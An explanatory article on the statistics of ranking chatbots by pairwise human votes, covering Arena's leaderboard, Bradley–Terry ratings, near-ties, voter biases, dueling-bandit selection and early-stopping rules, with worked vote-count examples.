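Correcting for a suspected bias without checking it can make a ranking worse. Language-model judges often prefer longer answers, so a tester might adjust their verdicts for length. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports that this adjustment made it harder to find the best machine-written summaries in one dataset, because people had also rated the longer summaries higher.

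## People voting between chatbots

Most requests to a chatbot have no single correct answer, and developers who want to know which of two chatbots is better often ask people to vote. The best-known public vote runs on Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena, where visitors submit a prompt to two randomly chosen, anonymous models and pick the response they prefer (Willison, 2025). By 22 November 2026, the site had counted 9.24 million votes on 427 text models (Arena, 2026).

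### How often two voters agree

Suppose two people independently judge the same pair of answers, and each prefers answer A with probability p = ½ + m. They agree if both choose A or both choose B, so the chance of agreement is

p² + (1 − p)² = ½ + 2m²

| Share of voters who prefer A | Chance that two voters agree |
|---|---|
| 55% | 50.5% |
| 60% | 52% |
| 70% | 58% |
| 80% | 68% |
| 90% | 82% |

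Low agreement is normal for close answers and doesn't make the votes useless. If 60% of voters prefer A, about 263 votes are enough to detect the preference. Showing that voters agree more often than chance would take about 6,600 pairs of votes, because two voters would agree only 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement doesn't record which answer won, so its excess over chance depends on the square of the margin, a weakness it shares with the duo-trio test for food.

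Judges agree much more often when the difference is clear. If two judges were each as accurate as GPT-5 in Landesberg's test (66.3% on close pairs and 94.1% on clear ones) and their errors were independent, they would agree on about 55% of the close pairs and 89% of the clear ones. Agreement would be slightly higher if some pairs in each group were easier than others.

Voters can also show a weak preference by declaring a tie. Lee examined 34 pairs of models on Arena, each with at least 200 votes that picked a winner. In the median pair, 11.4% of votes were ties. Among pairs of nearly equal models, the figure was 21.1%, so nearly four in five votes still picked a winner.

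### Three reasons for an even split

Those voters may have real preferences that happen to balance, or they may be guessing. An even split can arise in three ways:

- The two answers are equally good.
- The voters want different things. Half prefer a short answer, for example, and half prefer a detailed one.
- One answer is better, but the voters can't tell. It may be the only one with the right drug dose, and nobody checks.

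Asking each voter twice would distinguish divided tastes from guessing. Suppose half the voters choose the short answer 90% of the time and the other half choose it 10% of the time. If they see the pair again after they have forgotten it, 82% will repeat their first choice, compared with 50% of people who guess. About 26 voters would be enough to detect the difference. Arena's data can't be used this way, because more than 99.9% of the prompts in Lee's well-sampled pairs received only one vote per pair of models.

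Repeated votes can't distinguish equal quality from a difference that voters miss, because people guess in both cases. A check from outside the vote can, such as an expert's opinion or a test of whether the code runs. If the two models are equally good, a company can keep the cheaper one. If votes split because users want different things, it may do better to offer both. If users can't tell which model is better, it needs better judges.

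Two models can also split the votes evenly because each is better at different tasks. Voters might agree almost perfectly about each pair of answers, preferring one model for mathematics and the other for programming. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives an example from the research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one index. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, but Fable led on software engineering by 167 to 164.

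### From leaderboard points to votes

Arena rates models on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. The original Elo system updates ratings after every game, so the order of the games affects the result. In the post *Chatbot Arena* (2023), LMSYS, which then ran the site, announced a move from this system to the Bradley–Terry model, which fits all the votes together. LMSYS reported much more stable ratings and precise confidence intervals with the new method.

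The ratings still use the Elo scale. If one model is D points ahead, its chance of winning a decisive vote is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one that the higher-rated model wins a vote. In the Bradley–Terry model, a lead of D points corresponds to a gap relative to judge noise, g/γ, of about D/174. The vote-count formula then gives the number of direct votes needed to detect each lead.

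| Lead in points | Share of decisive votes | Decisive votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 64.0% | about 134 |
| 50 | 57.1% | about 515 |
| 20 | 52.9% | about 3,200 |
| 10 | 51.4% | about 12,700 |
| 5 | 50.7% | about 51,000 |

For small leads, the number is about 1.27 million divided by D², where D is the lead in points. A lead of 70 points or less counts as a near-tie because its margin is 0.10 or less.

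If 21.1% of votes are ties, a tester needs about 16,100 votes to get 12,700 decisive ones. Some analysts instead count a tie as half a vote for each model. This makes the margin smaller, but half-votes also vary less than whole votes, so the tester needs the same number of decisive votes under either method. Lee reports that counting half-votes raises the number of votes needed, in one case from 186 to 300, but Lee's formula leaves out the lower variation.

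### The top of the Arena leaderboard

Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the text ranking in the week of 16–22 November 2026. The scores below come from *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of the ranking by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

| Rank | Model | Score | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 1527 ± 10 | 4,262 |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 1520 ± 5 | 27,193 |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon | 1513 ± 9 | 5,555 |
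| 4 | Muse Wonder | 1511 ± 6 | 16,158 |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 1506 ± 6 | 18,286 |
| 6 | Claude Fable 5 | 1504 ± 4 | 45,315 |
| 7 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 1503 ± 9 | 5,216 |
| 8 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1503 ± 3 | 84,188 |
| 9 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1503 ± 5 | 22,408 |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 1501 ± 4 | 64,074 |

The intervals are about as wide as expected from the number of votes. When a model wins close to half of n decisive votes, the standard deviation of its rating is about 347/√n points, so a 95% interval is about ±681/√n points. For Carbon's 4,262 votes, that is ±10.4 points.

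Carbon leads Argon by 7 points, which corresponds to winning 51% of the votes between them. Combining the uncertainty in their ratings gives a margin of about ±11 points on that lead. Two equal models would show a gap of 7 points or more about 22% of the time. IT之家 therefore treats gaps within the error range as ties. A week earlier, it had reported Carbon 4 points ahead.

Detecting a true lead of 7 points would take about 26,000 decisive votes between these two models. But Arena matches each model against many others, and the errors in the two ratings add up. Each model would need about 52,000 votes, even if all its opponents' ratings were known exactly, and Carbon has less than a tenth of that.

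New models arrive long before the old ones have enough votes to be told apart. In early September, IT之家 listed Claude Fable 5 first, with a score of 1507, and Claude Opus 4.6 second, with 1505. Over the next 11 weeks, Fable 5 received about 18,000 more votes and Opus 4.6 about 12,000. By then the gap was 1 point, and the two models had fallen to sixth and eighth place. Each would have needed about 634,000 votes to establish the original 2-point lead. At that autumn's rate, Fable 5 would have taken about seven years to receive that many.

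Gemini 4 Carbon was also only 45 points ahead of the model in thirtieth place, which means it would win 56% of the decisive votes between them. Every pair among the top 30 is therefore a near-tie. Gaps can be even smaller within a category, such as software and IT services, where Arena's top two models were 1 point apart. Confirming such a lead would take about 1.27 million votes between the two models, roughly 40% of all the votes in the category.

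Arena can rank 427 models only because the Bradley–Terry model combines results from different opponents. Those models form about 91,000 pairs, so dividing the votes evenly would give each pair only about 100. The method assumes that one number per model is enough to predict every match. If a terse model does unusually well against one opponent and badly against another, neither its rating nor the interval around it will show that.

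The way Arena presents its ranking can make small leads look more certain than they are. In October 2025, an earlier version of the leaderboard, LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025), showed an interval next to each score and ranked two models joint first. In November 2026, the main table showed separate ranks, scores and prices, but no intervals.

To collect votes faster, Arena has also been turning 10% of single-model chats into battles between two random models since March 2026, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). Since May it has counted those votes in the ranking. If the user skips the vote, Arena drops the battle, so every vote collected this way chooses a winner. The prompts in these sessions tend to be longer and harder, which may help voters see differences but also changes what the ranking measures.

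### How common near-ties are

Lee compared Arena with MT-Bench, a benchmark in which people judge models' answers to a fixed set of prompts. The study covers 34 pairs of models from Arena and 15 from MT-Bench.

| | Arena | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Median margin | 0.321 (26 votes needed) | 0.285 (32) |
| Margin at the 25th percentile | 0.190 (73) | 0.187 (75) |
| Margin at the 10th percentile | 0.082 (395) | 0.047 (1,175) |
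| Near-ties | 6 of 34 (17.6%) | 3 of 15 (20%) |
| Votes needed for the median near-tie | 506 | 1,878 |

In the table, a few dozen votes settle the median comparison, and only near-ties need hundreds or thousands. This contradicts Lee's summary that most comparisons have small margins and need far more votes than people usually collect.

Lee also concludes that fixed prompts produce larger margins, but the MT-Bench margin is smaller than the Arena margin at all three points in the table. This doesn't show that fixed prompts make comparisons harder, because the two samples contain different pairs of models and, with only 15 pairs, Lee's 95% interval for the MT-Bench margin at the 10th percentile runs from 0.007 to 0.230. In a separate test with 100 votes per pair, MT-Bench differences were easier to detect. That test appears to include about 100 Arena pairs instead of 34, which may explain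 why the results conflict.

Lee's explanation is that preferences vary about 1.5 times as much from prompt to prompt on Arena as on MT-Bench. For model pairs that appear in both datasets, Lee calculated each prompt's win rate and measured how much these rates varied. However, nearly every Arena prompt has only one vote, so its win rate is either 0 or 1, and the measure counts all the randomness in individual votes as variation between prompts. MT-Bench has several votes per prompt, which average out some of that randomness. Lee's median figures for variation are 0.102 between prompts and zero within them for Arena, and 0.066 and 0.015 for MT-Bench. Comparing the totals of the two parts reduces the ratio from about 1.5 to about 1.3, and the remaining difference may only mean that the votes on Arena were less one-sided.

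The same problem affects Lee's check that votes are independent. Lee allowed for correlation between votes on the same prompt and found almost no effect, but with one vote per prompt there are hardly any such votes to correlate. Votes on different prompts could still be correlated if voters share a taste or make the same error. A correlation of 0.001 among all the votes would leave an error of about 11 Elo points that more votes couldn't reduce, while the top ten spans 26 points.

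The margins are stable as votes accumulate. Lee compared each pair's margin after 50 votes with its final margin and found a rank correlation of 0.93. The pairs that looked like near-ties at first still did after 200 votes or more. This suggests that near-ties come from the models themselves, not from Arena's way of choosing matches.

Lee found near-ties in other kinds of output too. For images, 710 of 5,016 comparisons (14.2%) had a margin of 0.10 or less, and the median one of these needed about 1,600 votes. For computer programs, 27 of 66 pairs (41%) were that close, with a median of 1,364 votes, even though voters could run the programs before choosing. Lee suggests that people also judge how readable and efficient the code is and how good the interface looks, which running a program doesn't fully settle.

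These two shares are much less reliable than the one for Arena, because Lee included comparisons with as few as ten decisive votes. With ten votes, a comparison counts as a near-tie if the votes split 5–5 or 6–4. A model that really wins 70% of votes gets such a result about a third of the time. (The code data may also count some pairs twice. Lee describes ten models, which can form only 45 pairs.)

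The Arena share of 17.6% is probably far too low for today's leading models. In many of Lee's pairs, one model was much stronger, and users had voted on those pairs often. Someone choosing between models now is more likely to compare two from the top of the leaderboard, where most pairs are nearly tied.

### Information without a direction

Lee proves that no test is reliable when the votes provide too little total evidence, and claims that a reliable test always exists when they provide enough.

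That fails in a simple case. Suppose model A wins 75% of votes on half the prompts and 25% on the rest, and each prompt gets one vote. Each vote is far from a coin toss for its own prompt and adds about 0.13 to the total. A hundred votes add about 13, well above Lee's minimum of about 1.2 for the usual standard of proof. But a tester who doesn't know which prompts favor A sees independent votes that go to A half the time. Two identical models would produce the same pattern, so even a million more votes wouldn't help the tester tell the models apart.

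Lee's proof uses a test that weights each vote by the true margin on its prompt, so the tester has to know beforehand which prompts favor which model. For a tester who doesn't know this, the margins can cancel across prompts even when Lee's total of squared margins is large.

If two people voted on each prompt, they would agree 62.5% of the time instead of 50%, and about 170 prompts would be enough to detect that. The tester would then know that the models differ from prompt to prompt, even though neither is better overall. Finding an overall winner depends on the square of the average margin, whereas Lee's total depends on the average of the squared margins.

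### Choosing which prompts to use

Lee argues that collecting more votes on the more informative prompts rarely helps. Lee divides prompts into types and proves that, in the worst case, no plan does much better than giving each type votes in proportion to how often it occurs.

In the proof, an imaginary opponent puts the entire difference between the models into whichever prompt type has the fewest votes relative to its frequency. Proportional voting leaves no type with too few votes for its frequency. The theorem therefore applies to a tester who has no idea where the difference lies. Lee applies it to Arena because the difference there seems to be spread thinly over many prompts. But if every type has the same margin, it's clear without a theorem that how the votes are divided doesn't matter.

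For differences concentrated in a few types, Lee proposes a two-stage method:

1. Collect a small, equal number of votes on every type.
2. Keep the 10–30% of types where the votes are most one-sided.
3. Spend the remaining votes on those types.

Lee tried this on existing votes. On Arena, with prompts grouped into broad types such as language, the method didn't improve the chance of detecting a difference and sometimes reduced it. On MT-Bench, the average chance rose from 6.7% to 8.1%, and the largest gain for any pair was 17.5 percentage points. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate detects a "difference" between identical models 5% of the time, so both averages are close to what votes carrying no information would give. The experiment therefore gives little evidence of how the method would do with enough votes.

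The two-stage method can also pick the wrong model. Suppose A wins 55% of votes on nine tenths of the prompts, and B wins 80% on the remaining tenth. A is better overall, with 51.5% of the votes. But the method would keep the most one-sided prompts and show a clear win for B.

*Label-Efficient Model Selection for Text Generation* (Ashury-Tahan, Sznajder and colleagues, 2024) introduces DiffUse, a method that uses the models' answers to choose which prompts to have judged. DiffUse turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then subtracts one model's list from the other's. It groups prompts with similar differences and asks the judge to compare the models' answers to one prompt from each group. In tests on 666 pairs of models in six sets of summarization and question-answering tasks, DiffUse identified the better model more often than choosing prompts at random did,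 and needed up to 75% fewer judgments.

Savings of that size are plausible. Suppose the two models give nearly identical answers to half the prompts and have a margin of 0.10 on the rest. With random prompts, the margin is 0.05 and the tester needs about 1,050 votes. Using only the prompts with different answers takes about 263 votes, which is 75% fewer. Developers comparing two spam filters can similarly save labels by labeling only the emails on which the filters disagree. Lee's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that the tester starts without knowing which prompts are informative, and two answers that say the same thing strongly suggest that a prompt is uninformative. That information comes from the answers. When Ashury-Tahan and colleagues grouped prompts instead of answers, the results weren't consistently better than random selection.

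In the task with the smallest gaps between models, the version of DiffUse that stops when confidence is high enough usually reached its limit of 200 judgments without a verdict. Short answers also gave it less information to use. These experiments used an automatic score that compares each answer with one written by a person, so the number of judgments saved may be different with human voters.

DiffUse also exaggerates the winner's lead, because it tends to select prompts on which the better model does especially well. This bias disappears completely only when the judge has seen every prompt. The bias is acceptable for a company that only needs to know which model to use. A company deciding whether an improvement is worth twice the price needs to know the size of the lead, so it should use random prompts or correct for the selection.

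### Biases that more votes confirm

Voters may like long answers, tidy formatting or a friendly tone more than they would if they studied the content. In the Bradley–Terry model, such a taste adds to the utility of each answer, and only the difference between the two answers affects the vote:

log-odds of a vote for A = (quality gap + b · style gap) / γ

Here b is how much voters value the style. A preference for longer answers, however strong, has no effect when both answers are equally long, but it gives a model that always writes more an advantage in every vote.

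When two models are close in quality, a small advantage in formatting can reverse the result. Suppose model A is 10 Elo points better than model B in quality, but B's formatting is worth 20 points. B then leads by 10 points and gets 51.4% of the votes. After 100 votes, A has about a 43% chance of being level or ahead. That chance falls to about 19% after 1,000 votes and to below 0.1% after 12,700.

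Position bias is easier to correct for. If two equal answers appear side by side and the left one wins 60% of the time, showing each model on the left half the time cancels the advantage on average. Each vote between close models then carries slightly less information, so the tester needs only about 9% more votes.

Arena found two biases in the votes from converted chats. Voters favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been chatting with. Random placement doesn't remove the second bias, because that bias favors companies whose models people already use a lot. Arena corrected for both by adding a term for each to the Bradley–Terry fit, which removes their estimated effects from the ratings.

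Such a correction works when the same model appears both with and without the advantage. A style that a model uses in every answer is harder to separate from its quality, because the fit has to estimate the style's effect from other models, which may differ in many other ways. Users may also have good reasons for liking the style. A developer who wants satisfied customers could reasonably count a preference for friendly answers as part of quality, while one who wants accurate medical advice probably shouldn't.

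Companies can also tune a model to suit the voters. In a 2025 interview quoted by Willison, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that the version Meta had released "actually has no tuning for that at all, so it's further down". If tuning for Arena can move a model several places without making it more useful, a lead of a few points is weak evidence of quality, even when the intervals are narrow.

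### Models that tie on one test and not on another

Everyday chat may not be demanding enough to separate the best models. In the November text ranking, Claude Fable 5.2 scored the same as Claude Opus 4.6, a model several releases older. But Fable 5.2 came first in Arena's web development ranking, where IT之家 listed it at 1824, 58 points above OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. About 380 votes are enough to detect a lead of that size. Fable 5.2 also led the ranking for agents, models that carry out tasks with tools, with a net improvement of 27.4% against 13.9% for Astra. That ranking is based on signs of how well the work went, such as whether users downloaded the files or had to try again.

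Benchmarks can also hide a difference between models. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 were roughly tied at the top of Epoch AI's index. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested them and four other models on tasks from Epoch's own work, graded by hand against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 65% on average, 17 points below Fable 5.2, though none of the six models met the standard.

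*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that in the previous round, by contrast, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both scored 65%, although Jaeho Lee had put them 2 points apart on the index. The index scores also change. Fable 5.1 had risen from 164 to 166 by late October, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). A change that large could create or remove a tie at the top.

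Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks might miss differences in real work because they often contain only tasks that are easy to grade, and because developers sometimes train their models to do well on them. At Epoch, the models also had to find the relevant background themselves, and the graders knew what good work on each task looked like. Many Arena voters lack that knowledge when they ask about an unfamiliar subject.

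However, the 17-point gap comes from few tasks. The October round used 11. If the November round used about the same number, the gap is statistically significant only if the difference between the two models on each task had a standard deviation below about 25 points. It could be larger, since a model can easily do well on one task and fail another. More tasks would show whether the gap is real, but experts would have to grade each one by hand, which takes much longer than a vote.

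## Choosing the best of several models

Epoch's graders judged six models, and many developers face a similar choice. Suppose a team wants to use the best of six models and can choose which two to show each voter. At the start, the team doesn't know which model is best or by how much. The best one would win 60%, 55%, 52%, 51% and 50.5% of votes against its five rivals, so its margins over 50% are 0.10, 0.05, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.005.

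Finding the best of several models by comparing them in pairs is what computer scientists call a dueling bandit problem. In the original multi-armed bandit problem, a gambler has several slot machines, or "arms", and learns which pays best by playing them. In 2009, Yue and Joachims studied a version for search engines in which each play compares two arms and reveals only the winner. Some versions count a loss each time they show a user a weak model's answer, because a real person had to read it. In best-arm identification, which fits this team better, only the final choice counts.

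### Dropping the weak models

The usual method is elimination. The team collects votes on all the models, drops any that the votes show to be worse than another, and spends further votes on the rest. The vote-count formula gives the cost of ruling out each rival:

| Margin behind the best model | Votes needed | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | about 260 | 0.2% |
| 0.05 | about 1,050 | 0.8% |
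| 0.02 | about 6,600 | 5% |
| 0.01 | about 26,300 | 19% |
| 0.005 | about 105,200 | 75% |

The total is about 139,000 votes, three quarters of them for the closest rival. Without elimination, giving every rival as many votes as the closest one would take 526,000. (Both figures leave out the votes needed to discover which model to test the others against. They also allow a 10% chance of a miss for each rival. For a 90% chance of ruling out all five, the team needs about 212,000.)

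In general, the cost is proportional to the sum of 1/m² over the rivals. Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026), in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, give it as

log(1/δ) · (1/m₁² + 1/m₂² + …)

up to constants and smaller logarithmic factors, where δ is the allowed chance of a wrong answer. The method has to find the Condorcet winner, the model that would get more than half the votes against every other.

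No method can do better if the best model is also every rival's strongest opponent. To rule out a rival, the team has to show that it loses to another model. A vote with margin m supplies evidence of about 2m², so ruling out a rival takes on the order of log(1/δ)/m² votes even against its strongest opponent. Each vote involves only two models, so the votes needed for the different rivals add up.

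The condition holds under strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if A ranks above B, A does at least as well as B against every other model (Chen, Gopi and colleagues, 2016, *Competitive analysis of the top-K ranking problem*). The Bradley–Terry model has this property, but real votes may not have it.

Suppose the closest rival, B, loses to the best model by 0.005 but loses to a third model, C, by 0.10. If a Condorcet winner exists, it can't be B, and about 260 votes between B and C are enough to show that. The team saves nearly all of the 105,200 votes it would have used to compare B with the best model. But it first has to find C, and with many models that search can take more votes than the test. Saad and colleagues prove that their elimination method balances the votes needed for searching and testing about as well as any method can.

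People who score models one at a time can also concentrate their effort. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* recommends choosing the next model to score with probability inversely proportional to its current rank. With six models, the leader then gets 41% of the ratings and the last model 7%. This is the best split if errors near the top matter most and all the scores are equally noisy, but it keeps assigning ratings to a leader that is already far ahead. A second method in the same paper therefore picks the model whose next rating would most reduce uncertainty in the ranking.

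### Accepting a near-best model

If the team accepts any model within 0.02 of the best, it can stop collecting votes on a rival once it has enough to detect a margin of 0.02, even if those votes don't show which model is better. The three closest rivals then need about 6,600 votes each, and the total falls from 139,000 to about 21,000. With a tolerance of 0.05, the total falls to about 4,500.

In *Clinical Trial Design Enabling ε-Optimal Treatment Rules*, Manski and Tetenov (2015) apply the same idea to medicine. They call a rule for choosing treatments ε-optimal if its average result is within ε of the best treatment's, whatever the treatments' true effects. If two treatments differ by less than ε, either choice meets this standard, so the trial only has to be large enough to choose well when the difference is larger. They suggest setting ε to the smallest difference that doctors would consider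 meaningful.

A team can also calculate what a mistake costs. If it takes the majority's choice after n votes on a pair, the expected loss is the margin times the chance that the majority is wrong. With the normal approximation, that is m · Φ(−2m√n), where Φ(x) is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of x. After 1,000 votes:

| True margin | Chance of the wrong choice | Expected loss of win probability |
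|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.1% | 0.00004 |
| 0.02 | 10% | 0.0021 |
| 0.012 | 22% | 0.0027 |
| 0.005 | 38% | 0.0019 |

The expected loss is small when the models differ greatly, because the votes rarely favor the worse one, and also when they are nearly equal, because choosing the worse one makes little difference. The loss is at most about 0.085/√n after n votes, which is 0.0085 after 100 votes and 0.0027 after 1,000. For the closest rival, the full test uses more than 100,000 extra votes to avoid an expected loss of about 0.002.

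A team that keeps its old model unless the new one is significantly better will reject many real improvements. Tetenov (2017) calculates in *Choosing sample size in randomized experiments* that the worst expected loss from a one-sided 5% test is about five times the loss from taking the option with the higher average. The test therefore needs about 25 times as much data to bring its worst expected loss down to the same level.

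If the testers are also the customers, there is a limit to how many are worth testing. Kawato and Sakaguchi (2026), in *How Much to Experiment?*, consider a company with N customers that tries two versions on some of them, half on each, and then gives the rest whichever did better. Half the customers in the test get the worse version, so a larger test gives that version to more people before the company chooses. Using a normal approximation, they prove that testing more than N/3 customers always does worse than testing N/3. The best test size rises towards N/3 as the versions become harder to tell apart.

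With 30,000 customers, the limit is 10,000. If about half the customers are satisfied whichever version they get, a conventional test for a one-percentage-point difference in satisfaction would need about 105,000 people, far more than the company has. *Test & Roll* (Feit, 2018) similarly finds that the most profitable tests of websites, display advertising and catalogs are substantially smaller than conventional ones.

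### Small gains and rare failures

One objection is that small losses accumulate. Suppose a developer makes 20 successive choices between two versions, and the better version would win 51% of comparisons each time. With 1,000 votes per choice, the majority picks the worse version about 26% of the time, or in about five of the 20 choices. The final model would then lose to one built from 20 correct choices by about 55% to 45%, although each choice had an expected loss of only 0.0026 in win probability.

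That is a good reason to care about small gains, but not necessarily to run longer tests. Choosing with 1,000 votes instead of a coin toss captures almost half of the gain available from each choice, with less than 4% of the votes in a full test. A developer with many changes to try therefore gains about 12 times as much per vote from short tests. Long tests make more sense when there are few changes to try or each one is expensive to build.

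According to *How to Sample and When to Stop Sampling* (Adusumilli, 2025), large technology companies run hundreds of tests a week on small product changes. Even with hundreds of millions of users, Google couldn't detect some of the effects it was interested in.

Rare, severe failures are a more serious objection. Suppose two chatbots are equally good except that one gives dangerous medical advice in one answer in 1,000. Even if every voter noticed the dangerous answers, that chatbot's share of the votes would fall by only 0.0005, and detecting a difference that small takes about 10.5 million votes. An expert who checked 3,000 of its answers would have a 95% chance of finding at least one such failure. A team should therefore test for severe failures separately, because a tolerance of 0.02 is safe only if each lost vote reflects a fairly minor fault.

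*Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) makes a similar criticism of public votes on image generators. A model can rank highly overall and still fail at particular tasks, such as rendering text, and the votes don't identify those failures.

### Stopping early

A team that counts votes as they arrive can often stop sooner. Suppose it knows that one of two models wins 55% of votes, but not which one. In Wald's sequential probability ratio test, each extra vote in a model's lead multiplies the odds that it is the better one by 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22. A lead of 15 votes brings the odds to about 20 to 1. Stopping at that lead takes about 136 votes on average, compared with about 280 for a fixed-size test that is wrong equally often.

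If the true margin is only 0.01, the same rule stops after about 220 votes and picks the worse model 35% of the time, but the expected loss is only 0.0035. Requiring 95% accuracy to avoid that loss would take thousands of votes.

Adusumilli argues that a fixed error probability can be the wrong target. The rule that minimizes the worst-case loss, including the cost of data, stops when the difference in averages times the number of observations reaches a threshold. For votes, that means stopping when one option leads by a fixed number. In the hardest case, the rule picks the worse option about 23% of the time. It needs 40% fewer observations on average than a fixed-size test with the same expected loss from wrong choices. Kaufmann and colleagues found no such advantage for two unknown averages, but they required a very small chance of error, however close the averages were.

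Stopping early requires a rule designed for it. In an ordinary 5% test, a lead is significant after n votes if it exceeds 1.96√n, which is 62 for 1,000 votes. If the team checks after every 100 votes and stops at the first significant result, it has about a 19% chance of a false alarm between two equal models by the tenth check. The lead between equal models fluctuates, so every check is another chance for it to be over the threshold. If the team never stops checking, a false alarm is practically certain. A false alarm does no harm if the team only has to pick one of two equal models, but it matters if switching is expensive or if the team publishes the result.

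*Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that lets evaluators check the results after every vote. It works like starting with $1 and betting on model A at even odds. If each bet is a tenth of the money, a vote for A multiplies the money by 1.1 and a vote for B multiplies it by 0.9. If A is no better than B, the money doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches $20 is at most 5%. The evaluators can therefore stop and choose A when the money reaches $20.

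If A really wins 55% of votes, this takes about 600 votes. That is more than Wald's test needs, because the guarantee now holds even if the team doesn't know the margin. If A wins less than 52.5%, however, bets of this size lose money in the long run. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues therefore adjust the bet based on the votes so far, and add a second gambler who bets on B.

### Speech systems in Indian languages

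*Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (Anand, Sankar and colleagues, 2026), a study of synthetic speech, shows that an overall ranking settles sooner than the order of close systems. The study used more than 120,000 comparisons of seven systems in ten Indian languages, made by 1,915 raters who each judged 150 sentences.

Anand and colleagues then checked how many raters they had needed. They counted a ranking as reliable once its rank correlation with the full ranking reached 0.95. About 100 raters were enough for all seven systems, and about 200 for five. The cut-off probably explains why fewer systems needed more raters. Swapping two neighbors lowers the correlation to 0.96 among seven systems, which still passes, but to 0.90 among five, which fails. A ranking of all seven from 100 raters could therefore count as reliable with one near-tied pair in the wrong order.

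Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro TTS came first by 72 points on an Elo-like scale. ElevenLabs v3 and Sonic 3 shared second place, with scores of 1056 and 1051. If the scale is the usual Elo scale, their gap of 5.5 points corresponds to a margin of about 0.008, which takes about 43,000 direct votes to detect. The study averaged fewer than 6,000 votes per pair.

The two systems tie partly because Anand and colleagues use a strict rule. They rank one system above another only if the systems' 95% intervals don't overlap, and these two intervals barely overlap. A direct test might have found a difference. But Anand and colleagues seem to have calculated the intervals as if each rater's many votes were independent, which would make the intervals too narrow.

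The order of the systems also varied by task. Speech 2.8 HD was fifth overall but first on the sentences designed to be difficult, although it covered only two of the ten languages. Skipped or invented words affected the votes less than expressive delivery did, probably because most systems rarely made such mistakes.

### Adaptive pairing for leaderboards

A leaderboard has to rank every model, so it can't discard the weak ones, but it can skip comparisons between models that are obviously far apart. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues use quicksort, a standard sorting method that picks one model, divides the others into better and worse, and repeats this within each group. For 46 models, quicksort compares about 230 of the 1,035 possible pairs on average.

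They tested the method on stored comparisons. Agreement here is the share of votes that match the ranking, averaged across all pairs. A random order scores 50%.

| Dataset | Models | Votes used | Agreement | Agreement using all votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 46 | 9.7% | 61.0% | 62.6% |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations | 19 | 21.8% | 59.3% | 59.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 17 | 6.8% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

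Much of the reduction in votes comes from allowing a higher chance of error in near-ties, which take many votes to resolve and matter less to the ranking. This alone cuts the votes by 27–41% compared with quicksort at a constant error rate. But the measure of success barely penalizes such errors, since reversing two models with a margin of 0.01 lowers the agreement for that pair only from 51% to 49%. The results are good evidence that a few votes can establish the general order, but they don't show that the method finds the best model.

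Choosing the prompts helped less. A language model that predicted which prompts would be informative beat random selection in 57–59% of trials. Picking prompts whose answers shared the fewest words did worse than random selection, unlike the DiffUse method, which compared the answers' meanings.

Adaptive pairing usually has a simpler design. *RAVEN-Eval* (2026), a test of video generators, first gives every model some comparisons. It then favors pairs with uncertain or similar ratings, with a bonus for models that have had few comparisons.

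Comparing some pairs of models more often than others can bias a ranking. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* that pairs with more votes have more influence on a Bradley–Terry fit. If the Bradley–Terry model doesn't describe people's preferences exactly, the choice of pairs can change the ranking, even with unlimited votes. They correct for this by dividing each vote's weight by the chance that the platform picks that pair. A vote on a pair with a 1% chance then counts ten times as much as a vote on a pair with a 10% chance.

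Their method also uses an AI judge's predictions, corrected against the human votes. In synthetic tests, it cut costs by up to 53% without losing precision. Rankings on real leaderboards can be very uncertain. In October 2026, the top model on Arena's mathematics ranking could have been anywhere from first to 29th. *Optimal Expert Annotation for Evaluating Sequential Decision Policies from Text Records* (2026) reports a test on Arena data in which its method needed 37–48% fewer labels than random selection for the same precision.

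These savings help only modestly when the models are close. Halving the number of votes needed lowers the smallest margin detectable on a fixed budget from, say, 0.010 to about 0.007.
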